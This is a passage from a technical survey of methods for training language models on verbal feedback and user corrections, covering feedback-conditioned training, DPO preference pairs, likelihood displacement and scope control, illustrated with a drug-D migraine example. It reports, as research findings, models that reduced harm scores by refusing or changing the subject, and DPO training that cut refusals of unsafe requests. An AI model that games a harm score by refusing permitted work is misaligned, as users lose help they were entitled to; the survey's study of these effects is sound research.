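
Liu and colleagues also trained a version with only good-or-bad labels. On summaries, raters preferred the version with fuller phrases 15.1 percent of the time and the version with bare labels 10.6 percent, with ties in 74.3 percent. (The paper's text gives 14.1 and 11.6.) The small difference isn't surprising, because "a worse summary" carries no more information about a particular summary than "Bad" does. The comparison is weak evidence either way about corrections that people write themselves.

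### Feedback in front of the answer it describes

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, use one answer per training example. Their method, ALT, has three steps, which the developer repeats:

1. The model answers a set of prompts.
2. A feedback provider describes each answer in words.
3. The developer puts each description in front of its prompt and trains the model to produce the answer it gave.

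From the second round on, the model generates answers with the desired feedback, such as "nontoxic", placed before the prompt. The provider then gives new feedback on these answers, so an answer that turns out toxic is labeled as toxic when the model trains on it. ALT also adds to the loss above a term that rewards variety and, in one experiment, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

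In that experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Software scored the toxicity of its continuations, and the researchers translated the scores into five descriptions, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They then recorded the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. These scores averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.148 for a model trained with Quark, and 0.082 for one trained with ALT. Quark is nearly the same method, but it marks the five levels with new tokens that the model has never been trained on. The comparison suggests that a model learns faster from labels made of words it has already been trained on.

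The paper also reports that ALT cut toxicity by 62 percent compared with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but this is probably too high because PPO's score of 0.218 came from an older version of the scoring software. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the same Quark model with the newer version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148.

For summarization, ALT converted a reward model's scores into five labels, from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 judged ALT's summaries better than PPO's half the time, and Quark's better than PPO's only 36 percent of the time. ALT used about 19,000 prompts and PPO used 116,000. The reduction was only in prompts, because ALT sampled 96 summaries for each one and trained on ten of them.

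For dialogue, GPT-3.5 gave each answer one of four descriptions, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". During training, the number of answers in the best category rose by 49 percent and the number of harmful ones fell by half. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained another model on the same judgements written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". This model also became less harmful, but partly by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

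All these labels came from short fixed lists. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote its own comments on the summaries, in ten words or fewer, the method failed. The trained model won 51 percent of comparisons with the model it had started from, and 33 percent against PPO. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect it failed because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave conflicting comments on the same summary. The comments were also vague, and several of those on the best summaries are variations on "accurate, concise and clear", which gives a model little to learn from.

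### The feedback-conditional policy

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, by Luo and colleagues (2025), gives this kind of training a probabilistic basis. Suppose the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes an answer $y$, and someone then gives feedback $f$ with probability $p(f \mid x, y)$. By Bayes' rule, the answers that receive this feedback have the distribution

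$$P(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y')}.$$

If $f$ is praise, answers likely to earn it become more probable. The same distribution solves the KL-regularised reinforcement learning objective when the reward is $\log p(f \mid x, y)$ and $\beta$ is 1. Nobody can compute $p(f \mid x, y)$, the probability that a person will make a particular comment, but training doesn't require it. The developer collects answers with feedback and minimises the loss at the start of this section, which brings the model close to this distribution in forward KL.

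In the experiments, Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight answers to each problem. Luo and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer and had GPT-5-nano comment on both. They then trained the model to produce each answer from a prompt that gave the comment, between special markers, followed by the problem. In a second stage, called bootstrapping, the model answered new problems from prompts with praise between the markers. Its answers received new comments, and the model trained on the answers with those comments in the prompt.

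The table compares this with fine-tuning on correct answers only, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a problem relative to one another. GRPO used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores.

| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
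| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After both stages, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though its loss did not use a score. Having the comments in the input matters a great deal. When Luo and colleagues trained the model to write the comments instead, its mathematics score fell to 9.1 percent.

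### The migraine correction as a training example

Suppose the original model gives one of three answers about drug D, and users sometimes reply, "That's right, thanks." The first two columns of numbers below are invented, and the other two follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| Answer | Original probability | Chance of praise | Probability when the input contains praise | After one round of bootstrapping |
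|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, drug D cures migraine." | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| The corrected answer about one trial | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| A refusal | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Praise makes the corrected answer four times as likely, but at first "cures" remains the most probable answer because the original model favoured it so strongly. Bootstrapping applies the same rule again, starting from the new probabilities, and this makes the corrected answer the most probable. This may partly explain why the second stage raised the mathematics score so much more than the first.

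This calculation does not use the user's correction, which enters the training data as an input alongside the original question: "You should have said it cut migraine days in one trial, not that it cures migraine." The target is "Yes, drug D cures migraine." The model therefore learns to produce the answer that the user objected to, even though the input contains the better one.

The method treats feedback as a description of an answer. Since a complaint describes a bad answer, a model that has learned the descriptions well will respond to a complaint with bad work. Luo and colleagues showed this on a set of mathematics problems. Their model solved 68.5 percent when its input contained praise, but only 17.1 percent when it contained a comment calling the answer incoherent, incomplete and disorganized. The original model solved 63.8 percent. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model, told to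 expect the same comments, scored between 76 and 78 percent whichever comment it received.

A developer who put the migraine correction between the markers, hoping the model would follow it, would therefore be prompting the model to write "cures" again. They would first have to rewrite the complaint as praise, perhaps "Correctly says that it cut migraine days in one trial, without calling it a cure." This praise singles out the right answer much better than "That's right, thanks". But the original model gives the right answer only one time in twenty, and few users praise an answer in such detail, so the training data may contain no praise like this. The Bayesian result covers only feedback that can occur in the training data, so for any other feedback the developer has to hope that the model generalizes.

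The complaints are also useful only if the model generalizes. If it treated each comment as an arbitrary label, training on the examples with complaints would not affect how it responds when given praise, and the method would amount to fine-tuning on the praised answers. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to connect complaints with praise, much as an image generator trained on pictures of bananas and surfers can draw a banana surfing.

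Luo and colleagues' results don't show that training on wrong answers helps. After the first stage, the model trained on right and wrong answers with comments scored lower on both sets of tests than the one trained on right answers alone. They attribute this to noise in the unfiltered data. The second stage isn't a clear test either, because GRPO also learns from wrong answers. Chain of Hindsight provides better evidence that bad answers help, since it beat fine-tuning on good answers alone. But its training texts usually show a bad answer and a better one to the same question, so the model has less to work out for itself.

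Praise can also mislead. If users who believed in a cure had praised the first answer as often as the corrected one, conditioning on praise wouldn't have changed the balance between the two. GPT-5-nano had the correct solution in its prompt, but real users usually don't have it. Abadal Lloret and colleagues' dialogue model shows what can happen when the judge, in this case GPT-3.5, is less reliable. When a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the model replied with sympathy for their "difficult situation" and suggested nothing. One example of "Harmless and very helpful" in GPT-3.5's instructions was a reply that only asked for more detail.

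### Detailed feedback, and none at all

A model given the full wording of the feedback as input could in principle learn where the fault was, why it mattered and how serious it was. The evidence is best for seriousness, because ALT's models learned to distinguish several grades of toxicity and helpfulness. Luo and colleagues' model also learned to associate comments with features of whole answers. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3 percent of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7 percent when the comment was plain praise.

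None of the three papers tested whether a model learns from the location of a fault or the reason for an objection. The templates in Chain of Hindsight and ALT's fixed labels contain neither. Luo and colleagues told GPT-5-nano not to mention in its summary comments where an answer went wrong or how it could improve. They also tried comments in the style of ordinary users, again without specifics. In a comparison with fewer updates per round, training on these comments gave a score of 32.8 percent in mathematics, against 35.3 for reviewer-style comments. That is encouraging for developers who have only casual remarks, but a remark like the migraine correction is more specific than either style.

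Specific comments do seem to help. *MulFeRL* (2026) found that bare verdicts worked much less well than comments that named the problem and a fix, when the same kind of feedback was used in training and testing. But that method has the model revise its answers over several turns, so the result doesn't show that a complaint about one answer improves the model's next first attempt.

Some kinds of feedback can also destabilize training. When Luo and colleagues asked for answers that would earn praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano praised their brevity, and the next round made them shorter still. The loss became unstable, and the researchers had to stop using praise about length. A developer who wanted to keep the migraine answer brief would have to watch for the same effect.

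Someone who asks about drug D won't put praise in front of the question. The developer's software can add it, but the developer then has to use the same phrase for every request or, as Luo and colleagues did, draw praise at random from a collection. If the software adds nothing, the loss doesn't determine what the model will do, because every training example for the feedback-conditional policy contained feedback. Luo and colleagues didn't train with an empty feedback slot, which they leave to future work. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) is part of later research that avoids the problem by using on-policy distillation, which gives the feedback only to the teacher.

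## Turning a correction into a preference pair, 2023–2026

After feedback-conditioned training, developers have to put praise in front of every request. Training on preference pairs avoids this because the model's input is only the user's request. The developer labels the refinement as preferred and the original answer as rejected, then trains the model with DPO, which widens the gap between the two texts' scores. Every correction comes with the answer it is about, so the developer already has the rejected text.

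### What the label leaves out

In the migraine example, the preferred text could be "In one trial, drug D cut the number of migraine days", and the rejected text is "Yes, drug D cures migraine." The label applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show which differences mattered to the user. If most refinements in a dataset are longer than the originals, the model can reduce its loss by writing longer answers, even if no corrector wanted them.

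A developer who labels the refinement as preferred also assumes that it made the requested change. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, 43 percent of the selected refinements missed the corrector's main point. Labelling those as preferred would train the model on some other difference from the original output.

A preference pair doesn't record how serious an error is. If a user objects to the word "cures", the pair is the same whether they think the word is sloppy or a danger to patients. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that require a bigger gap in score between two responses when the difference in quality is bigger. Someone still has to supply the size of that difference, and people rarely mention it when they correct a model.

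The label also doesn't show whether the preferred text is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a pair whose texts deserve 8 and 6 out of 10, and a model that usually writes answers worth 9. Making the better text more likely could make this model worse. A user's quick fix can cause a similar problem, because it may improve on one bad answer but still be worse than what the model normally writes.

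### Minimal revisions

A developer can make it clearer which difference between two answers matters by removing the others. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do this with Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model they want to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, then revises the answer to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, with instructions to copy everything that needs no correction. The researchers discard revisions that change the length too much.

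CLAIR was compared with three other ways of making preference pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens found in both texts as a share of those found in either. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

| How the pair was made | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: the model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43.1% | 1,108 |
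| Two answers by the model, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Two answers by other models, from an existing ranked dataset | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| The model's answer and a fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's revisions change an average of 1,108 characters, which is a lot for a minimal revision. They are only a little closer to the originals than two separate answers by the same model are to each other, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR has the best contrast "by a wide margin". In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a miscount of the Paris restaurants in a table and also adds a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. If a user had complained only about the miscount, the pair would also train the model to add that kind of remark.

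GPT-4 Turbo decides both what to fix and how, so CLAIR pairs aren't based on corrections from people. A developer could easily give the reviser a user's correction to follow. The harder problem is that DPO can go wrong when the two texts in a pair are very similar.

### How the corrected answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both migraine answers start with a log-probability of −10. Training could reach the same loss in two very different ways:

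| | Log-probability of the corrected answer | Log-probability of the original answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0.693 |
| The result the developer wants | −8 | −12 | 0.513 |
| Another possible result | −12 | −16 | 0.513 |

In the last row, the scores are $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$. The gap is 0.4, and $-\log \sigma(0.4)$ is 0.513. The loss has fallen as it should, but the corrected answer is now about seven times ($e^2$) less likely than before, and the original is about 400 times less likely. The probability lost by these two answers must go to others, and the loss does not control which ones. They could be good paraphrases, refusals, or claims that drug D "eliminates" migraine.

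Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected texts fell sharply after DPO, even on test data. In an experiment with models that process images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred text's score rose at first, then declined to about +2, still above its starting point of zero. The rejected text's score ended at −25, so nearly all of the gap came from making the rejected text less likely.

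The DPO formula shows why very similar texts are a problem. Suppose the correction changes only one word, turning "Yes, drug D cures migraine" into "Yes, drug D eases migraine." The opening "Yes, drug D" has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels out of the loss, which therefore does nothing to keep it likely. After the changed word, DPO makes "migraine" more likely following "eases" and less likely following "cures". The model represents these two contexts in nearly the same way, so lowering the probability of "migraine" after "cures" can also lower it after "eases".

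DPO can make even the replacement word less likely. In a language model, a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is the inner product of the token's vector and the vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Take a model that is learning to prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose their vectors are (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the vector for "Yes" is (−2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). If the text's vector moves by that amount, the logit of "No" changes by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. "No" and "Never" have so much in common that subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that favours "Yes". (This leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors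 themselves.)

Razin and colleagues saw this when they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The displacement was harmless here because the words that gained the most probability were other forms of "Yes", such as "yes".

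Using DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests had a more serious effect. The models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both texts were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. A developer could create the same kind of pair by collecting corrections to the tone of a model's refusals.

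Razin and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which pairs cause displacement. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors at each position in the preferred and rejected texts. They ranked the pairs in a dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred texts lost, and the preferred texts in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, so two texts with similar wording won't necessarily cause it. But the dataset they used for this comparison, UltraFeedback, pairs answers from different language models, and few of those are likely to be as similar as an answer and a lightly edited copy.

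*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers but measure similarity in different ways. DPO often harms mathematical reasoning, and the paper suggests this is because only a few answers to a problem are right, so probability taken from a right answer can easily go to a wrong one. Displacement is less dangerous for the migraine question because it has many acceptable answers.

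### Repairs and the evidence for them

An obvious fix is to add the fine-tuning loss on the preferred text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss in the worked example starts at 1.693. It falls to 1.313 if the corrected answer becomes more likely, but displacement, which lowered the loss without this term, now raises it to 1.713. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped preferred texts from losing probability, though it didn't test whether they would have lost probability without the term.

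Razin and colleagues got more refusals by training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped when they kept more. This filtering suits a developer with many pairs, but someone with a few thousand human corrections might have to discard about 85 percent of them, perhaps including most of the light edits.

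Anchored preference optimization (APO), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own repair, gives the developer more control over each text's probability. With the same scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ as in DPO, its two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

APO-zero makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down is for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred text. It makes both texts less likely, but lowers the rejected one more. The developer therefore has to judge whether the corrected texts are better than the model's usual answers. APO-zero doesn't rule out displacement. In the worked example, its loss falls by 0.100 for the result the developer wants and by 0.096 for the other result.

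D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each of the four kinds of pair and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Two answers by the model | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
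| Two answers from the existing dataset | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred text in the first and last rows, so the large difference between them is good evidence that revising an answer works better than replacing it. But the choice of loss mattered just as much. With plain DPO, training on CLAIR pairs gave worse results than training on ranked pairs of the model's own answers.

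CLAIR's lead also depends on the benchmark. On a later version, CLAIR gained at most 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 from training on the model's own ranked answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on CLAIR's revisions gained 2.70, so the rejected texts seem to have helped. The benchmark has about a thousand questions, and the researchers also used it to pick the best checkpoints, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence that one method is better.

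Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM2*, tested several repairs on pairs of texts that differed by only a few tokens. Their models label passages in patients' messages, for instance as questions about care. The researchers made the rejected texts by swapping, deleting or adding one label in a correct set. They compared training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a score that combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found.

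| Training | Score for main labels |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.0% |
| Then DPO | 70.2% |
| Then IPO, which aims for a gap of fixed size | 54.5% |
| Then Cal-DPO, which calibrates the scores | 66.8% |
| Then DPO-Positive, which also tries to keep the preferred text likely | 72.4% |
| Then the researchers' own method | 81.4% |

All four existing methods left the model worse than before. The researchers' method ignores formatting, gives extra weight to tokens that differ between the two texts, and adds a fine-tuning loss for any important token in the preferred text whose probability is low. This loss helped the most. A free-form answer has no label fields to show which tokens matter, but a correction can identify those tokens. The migraine user names "cures", so a developer could give that word extra weight.

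Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty behind DPO. They show that the DPO loss also fits an objective that applies this penalty only to the texts in the dataset. If a better answer exists outside the dataset, the best policy for that objective gives every text in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when a text's probability hasn't changed. In effect, a text that has lost half its probability gets twice the usual $\beta$.

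When a Llama model was trained on pairs of Reddit summaries, the preferred summaries lost probability with both methods, but less with SquaredPO than with DPO. After one pass through the data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the untrained model's 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for SquaredPO. After four passes, DPO's figure had fallen to 34.7 percent, while SquaredPO's was 51.0 percent. SquaredPO therefore protected the model from overtraining but hardly improved it.

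A broader comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), is less encouraging about new losses. It tested DPO and 19 variants, including APO and DPO-Positive, on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than DPO after adjustment for the number of comparisons, though the test was strict enough that even a four-point gain did not count as significant. The pairs also came from the model's own attempts, so the study is weak evidence about pairs made from edits, where these repairs should matter most.

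### One pair for each faulted passage

If the corrector marks the faults, a developer can make a separate preference pair for each one. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a question, a source document and two answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and could add comments. They also chose the better answer.

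The same Llama model then rewrote each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time, with all of that annotator's feedback in its prompt. Each step produced a pair in which the new version was preferred to the previous one. The researchers regenerated sequences in which a step changed too much. In all, 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

Annotating two answers this way took 455 seconds on average, only 9 percent longer than choosing the better one, probably because careful reading takes most of the time. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so annotators might well have endorsed each other's highlights. For the same reason, an annotator who left a passage unmarked didn't necessarily approve of it.

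CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on different preference pairs and had people compare the models' answers. An Elo rating summarises such comparisons, and a higher rating means more wins.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Final rewrites only, by fine-tuning | 0 | 1377 |
| Two answers, ranked by the annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| The original and a version with the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 |
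| The original and the final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring steps, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the last model's 169-point lead over the one trained on rankings means winning about 73 percent of the time. That lead is barely statistically significant, because people made only 263 comparisons across all the models. The 22-point lead over full rewrites isn't significant. The study therefore supports rewriting an answer using feedback on its passages, but it doesn't show that dividing the rewrite into steps helps.

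Step-by-step pairs were also hard to train on. With DPO, the model sometimes degenerated catastrophically. The researchers tried four losses for each kind of pair, and APO-down did best on all the pairs made from rewrites, although it had made Llama worse on CLAIR data. APO-down may have done best because the preferred text in an early step still contains all the later faults, so the developer wouldn't want to make it more likely. The model had also already been fine-tuned on the final rewrites. CH-Wang and colleagues add that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style and so worse than the original.

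### User edits as targets, pairs and costs

People who use a writing assistant often fix its drafts themselves because they need the finished text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on these edits. A developer can fine-tune on the edited text, use the draft and the edit as a preference pair, or train the model to keep the edit distance low. The edit distance retains the least information about the correction because it measures only how much text changed. Changing "cures" to "may help" gives a smaller distance than rewriting a greeting, even if leaving "cures" in the text could harm a patient.

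The theory depends on how far users take their edits. Misra and colleagues assume that an edit produces the ideal answer with at least some probability $\gamma$. Edited texts are then closer to the ideal than the drafts were:

$$\text{distance after editing} \le (1 - \gamma) \times \text{distance before editing}.$$

Distance here means the difference between two probability distributions over answers. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the original distance remains, but if it is 0.1, up to nine-tenths may remain. A model that imitates the edits keeps the remaining distance, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

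The theoretical limit on DPO's error has no such remainder, because DPO uses an edit only as evidence of which text is better. Its weakness is that it needs much more data if the recorded pairs provide little information about other answers the model might give. Training on costs works best when the original model already gives good answers fairly often and the cost is easy to predict. These results are upper limits on error, so they suggest when each method should do well but don't guarantee which will do better.

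In standard preference training, both texts in a pair are samples from the reference policy, but when the pair comes from an edit, a user wrote one of them. The edited text may contain phrases the model would almost never produce, and DPO can learn to tell the two texts apart by those phrases. Changing the scores also may not be enough to change what the model writes. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were much less likely than Llama's own answers before training, and they were still less likely afterward.

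Misra and colleagues justify using DPO with what they call a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user edits $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy makes the corrected migraine answer nine times as likely as the original, users must make that correction nine times as often as they undo it. From this, the researchers derive the Bradley–Terry model that DPO needs. For the equation to hold exactly, users must sometimes change "cut migraine days in one trial" back to "cures migraine". Real users probably never do that, so the equation can only be an approximation.

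In the experiments, a language model played the user and edited summaries and emails according to a hidden list of preferences. A "strong" user applied the whole list to each text, and a "weak" user applied only some of it. The table gives the strong user's average edit distance after training, relative to the length of the draft, where lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
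|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and fine-tuning losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning worked better on a strong user's edits than on a weak user's, and DPO did better than fine-tuning on the weak user's edits. But DPO also did better on emails edited by a strong user, so fine-tuning isn't always the better method when edits are thorough. Combining the two losses helped a lot with summaries. The fine-tuning loss may have prevented displacement, but Misra and colleagues didn't report the texts' probabilities. Models trained with either DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves, and the researchers trimmed the repeated text before scoring.

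In the last row, software tries each trained model and increasingly favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. This method was never the best, but it never did badly, which helps when a developer can't predict how thoroughly users will edit. The researchers didn't test training on costs, because their version was difficult to implement.

### When the corrector gives no replacement

All these methods need a better text. If a user says only "don't say it cures migraine", a developer can still use unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of words the corrector objected to. For a faulted token $u$ at position $t$, the loss is

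$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(\theta) = -\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(u \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The loss is 1.61 when "cures" has a probability of 0.8, and 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. The developer needs to know which word was wrong but doesn't have to supply a replacement. The loss can leave out the rest of the answer, whereas DPO's loss includes every word of a rejected text.

As with likelihood displacement, the loss doesn't determine which words become more likely instead. Suppose that after "Drug D" the model gives "cures" a probability of 0.80, "heals" 0.15 and "eases" 0.05. If training reduces "cures" to 0.20 and the other two keep their proportions, "heals" rises to 0.60 and "eases" to 0.20. The model uses the word the user objected to less often, but it still usually makes the same claim.

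D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mention several methods that train only on undesirable examples. For the migraine correction, these methods would ignore the replacement the user supplied. A developer could both penalise the word "cures" and fine-tune on the corrected answer. Even then, the loss would apply only to this question, and the developer would have to check separately whether the model still writes that antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

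## How far a correction should reach, 2024–2026

A user corrects one answer, but training on the correction changes weights that the model uses for all its answers. The correction about drug D might therefore change too few answers or too many. Fine-tuning and DPO specify what the model should do on the training prompts, and its behavior on other prompts depends on how the training generalizes. To control the scope, a developer can add training prompts that the correction should not affect, or keep the correction out of the weights and decide for each new request whether to use it.

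### Training on both sides of the boundary

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, wanted to train a model on a single sentence of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", without changing how it writes anything else. Their method is called C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, and has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request where it might apply.
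2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, which look similar but where it doesn't.
3. The developer adds out-of-scope prompts from an existing collection of unrelated questions.
4. The model to be trained answers every prompt, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
5. The developer trains the model to prefer the revised in-scope answers and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

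One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanations. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" was in scope, "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" was near-scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution was out of scope.

The loss combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}}).$$

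The three datasets $\mathcal{D}$ contain the in-scope pairs and the original answers to the out-of-scope and near-scope prompts. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training preserves those original answers. When Stephan and colleagues raised $\lambda_2$ above 0.1, the model followed the feedback much less, and overgeneralization hardly fell any further.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. Simple rules scored 14 of them, and GPT-4 judged the rest. In the table, adherence measures how much better the model followed the feedback on in-scope prompts than before, on a scale from −1 to 1. Overreach is the average size of the change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, in either direction. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus overreach.

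| Method | Adherence | Overreach | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, to be used only where it applies | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised in-scope answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
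| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that didn't change would score 0.5 overall, so DPO on in-scope pairs alone was worse than ignoring the feedback. Adding the model's original answers to other prompts to the training data reduced the overreach and improved adherence. DPO alone may have damaged the model's answers generally, as likelihood displacement can. Some of C3PO's remaining 0.150 may not be overreach, because the measure ignores direction and any random difference between two answers increases it.

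C3PO also affects how strongly the model changes inside the scope. Let $\pi^-$ be the original model and $\pi^+$ the same model when it revises an answer using the feedback. Stephan and colleagues show that the ideal result of DPO on such pairs is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^-(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose 10 percent of the original medical answers include a disclaimer, 30 percent of the revised ones do, and the answers are otherwise alike. The formula then puts a disclaimer in more than 99.9 percent of answers, though no user asked for one. Training can therefore greatly amplify a small habit of the reviser, although a single pass through the data, as in these experiments, may stop well short of what the formula predicts.

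### When the guess about scope is wrong

In C3PO, GPT-4 decides where the feedback applies, and the person who gave the feedback never sees the prompts GPT-4 writes. To catch mistakes, GPT-4's instructions include an example list of near-scope prompts in which one is actually in scope, and GPT-4 has to revise its own list.

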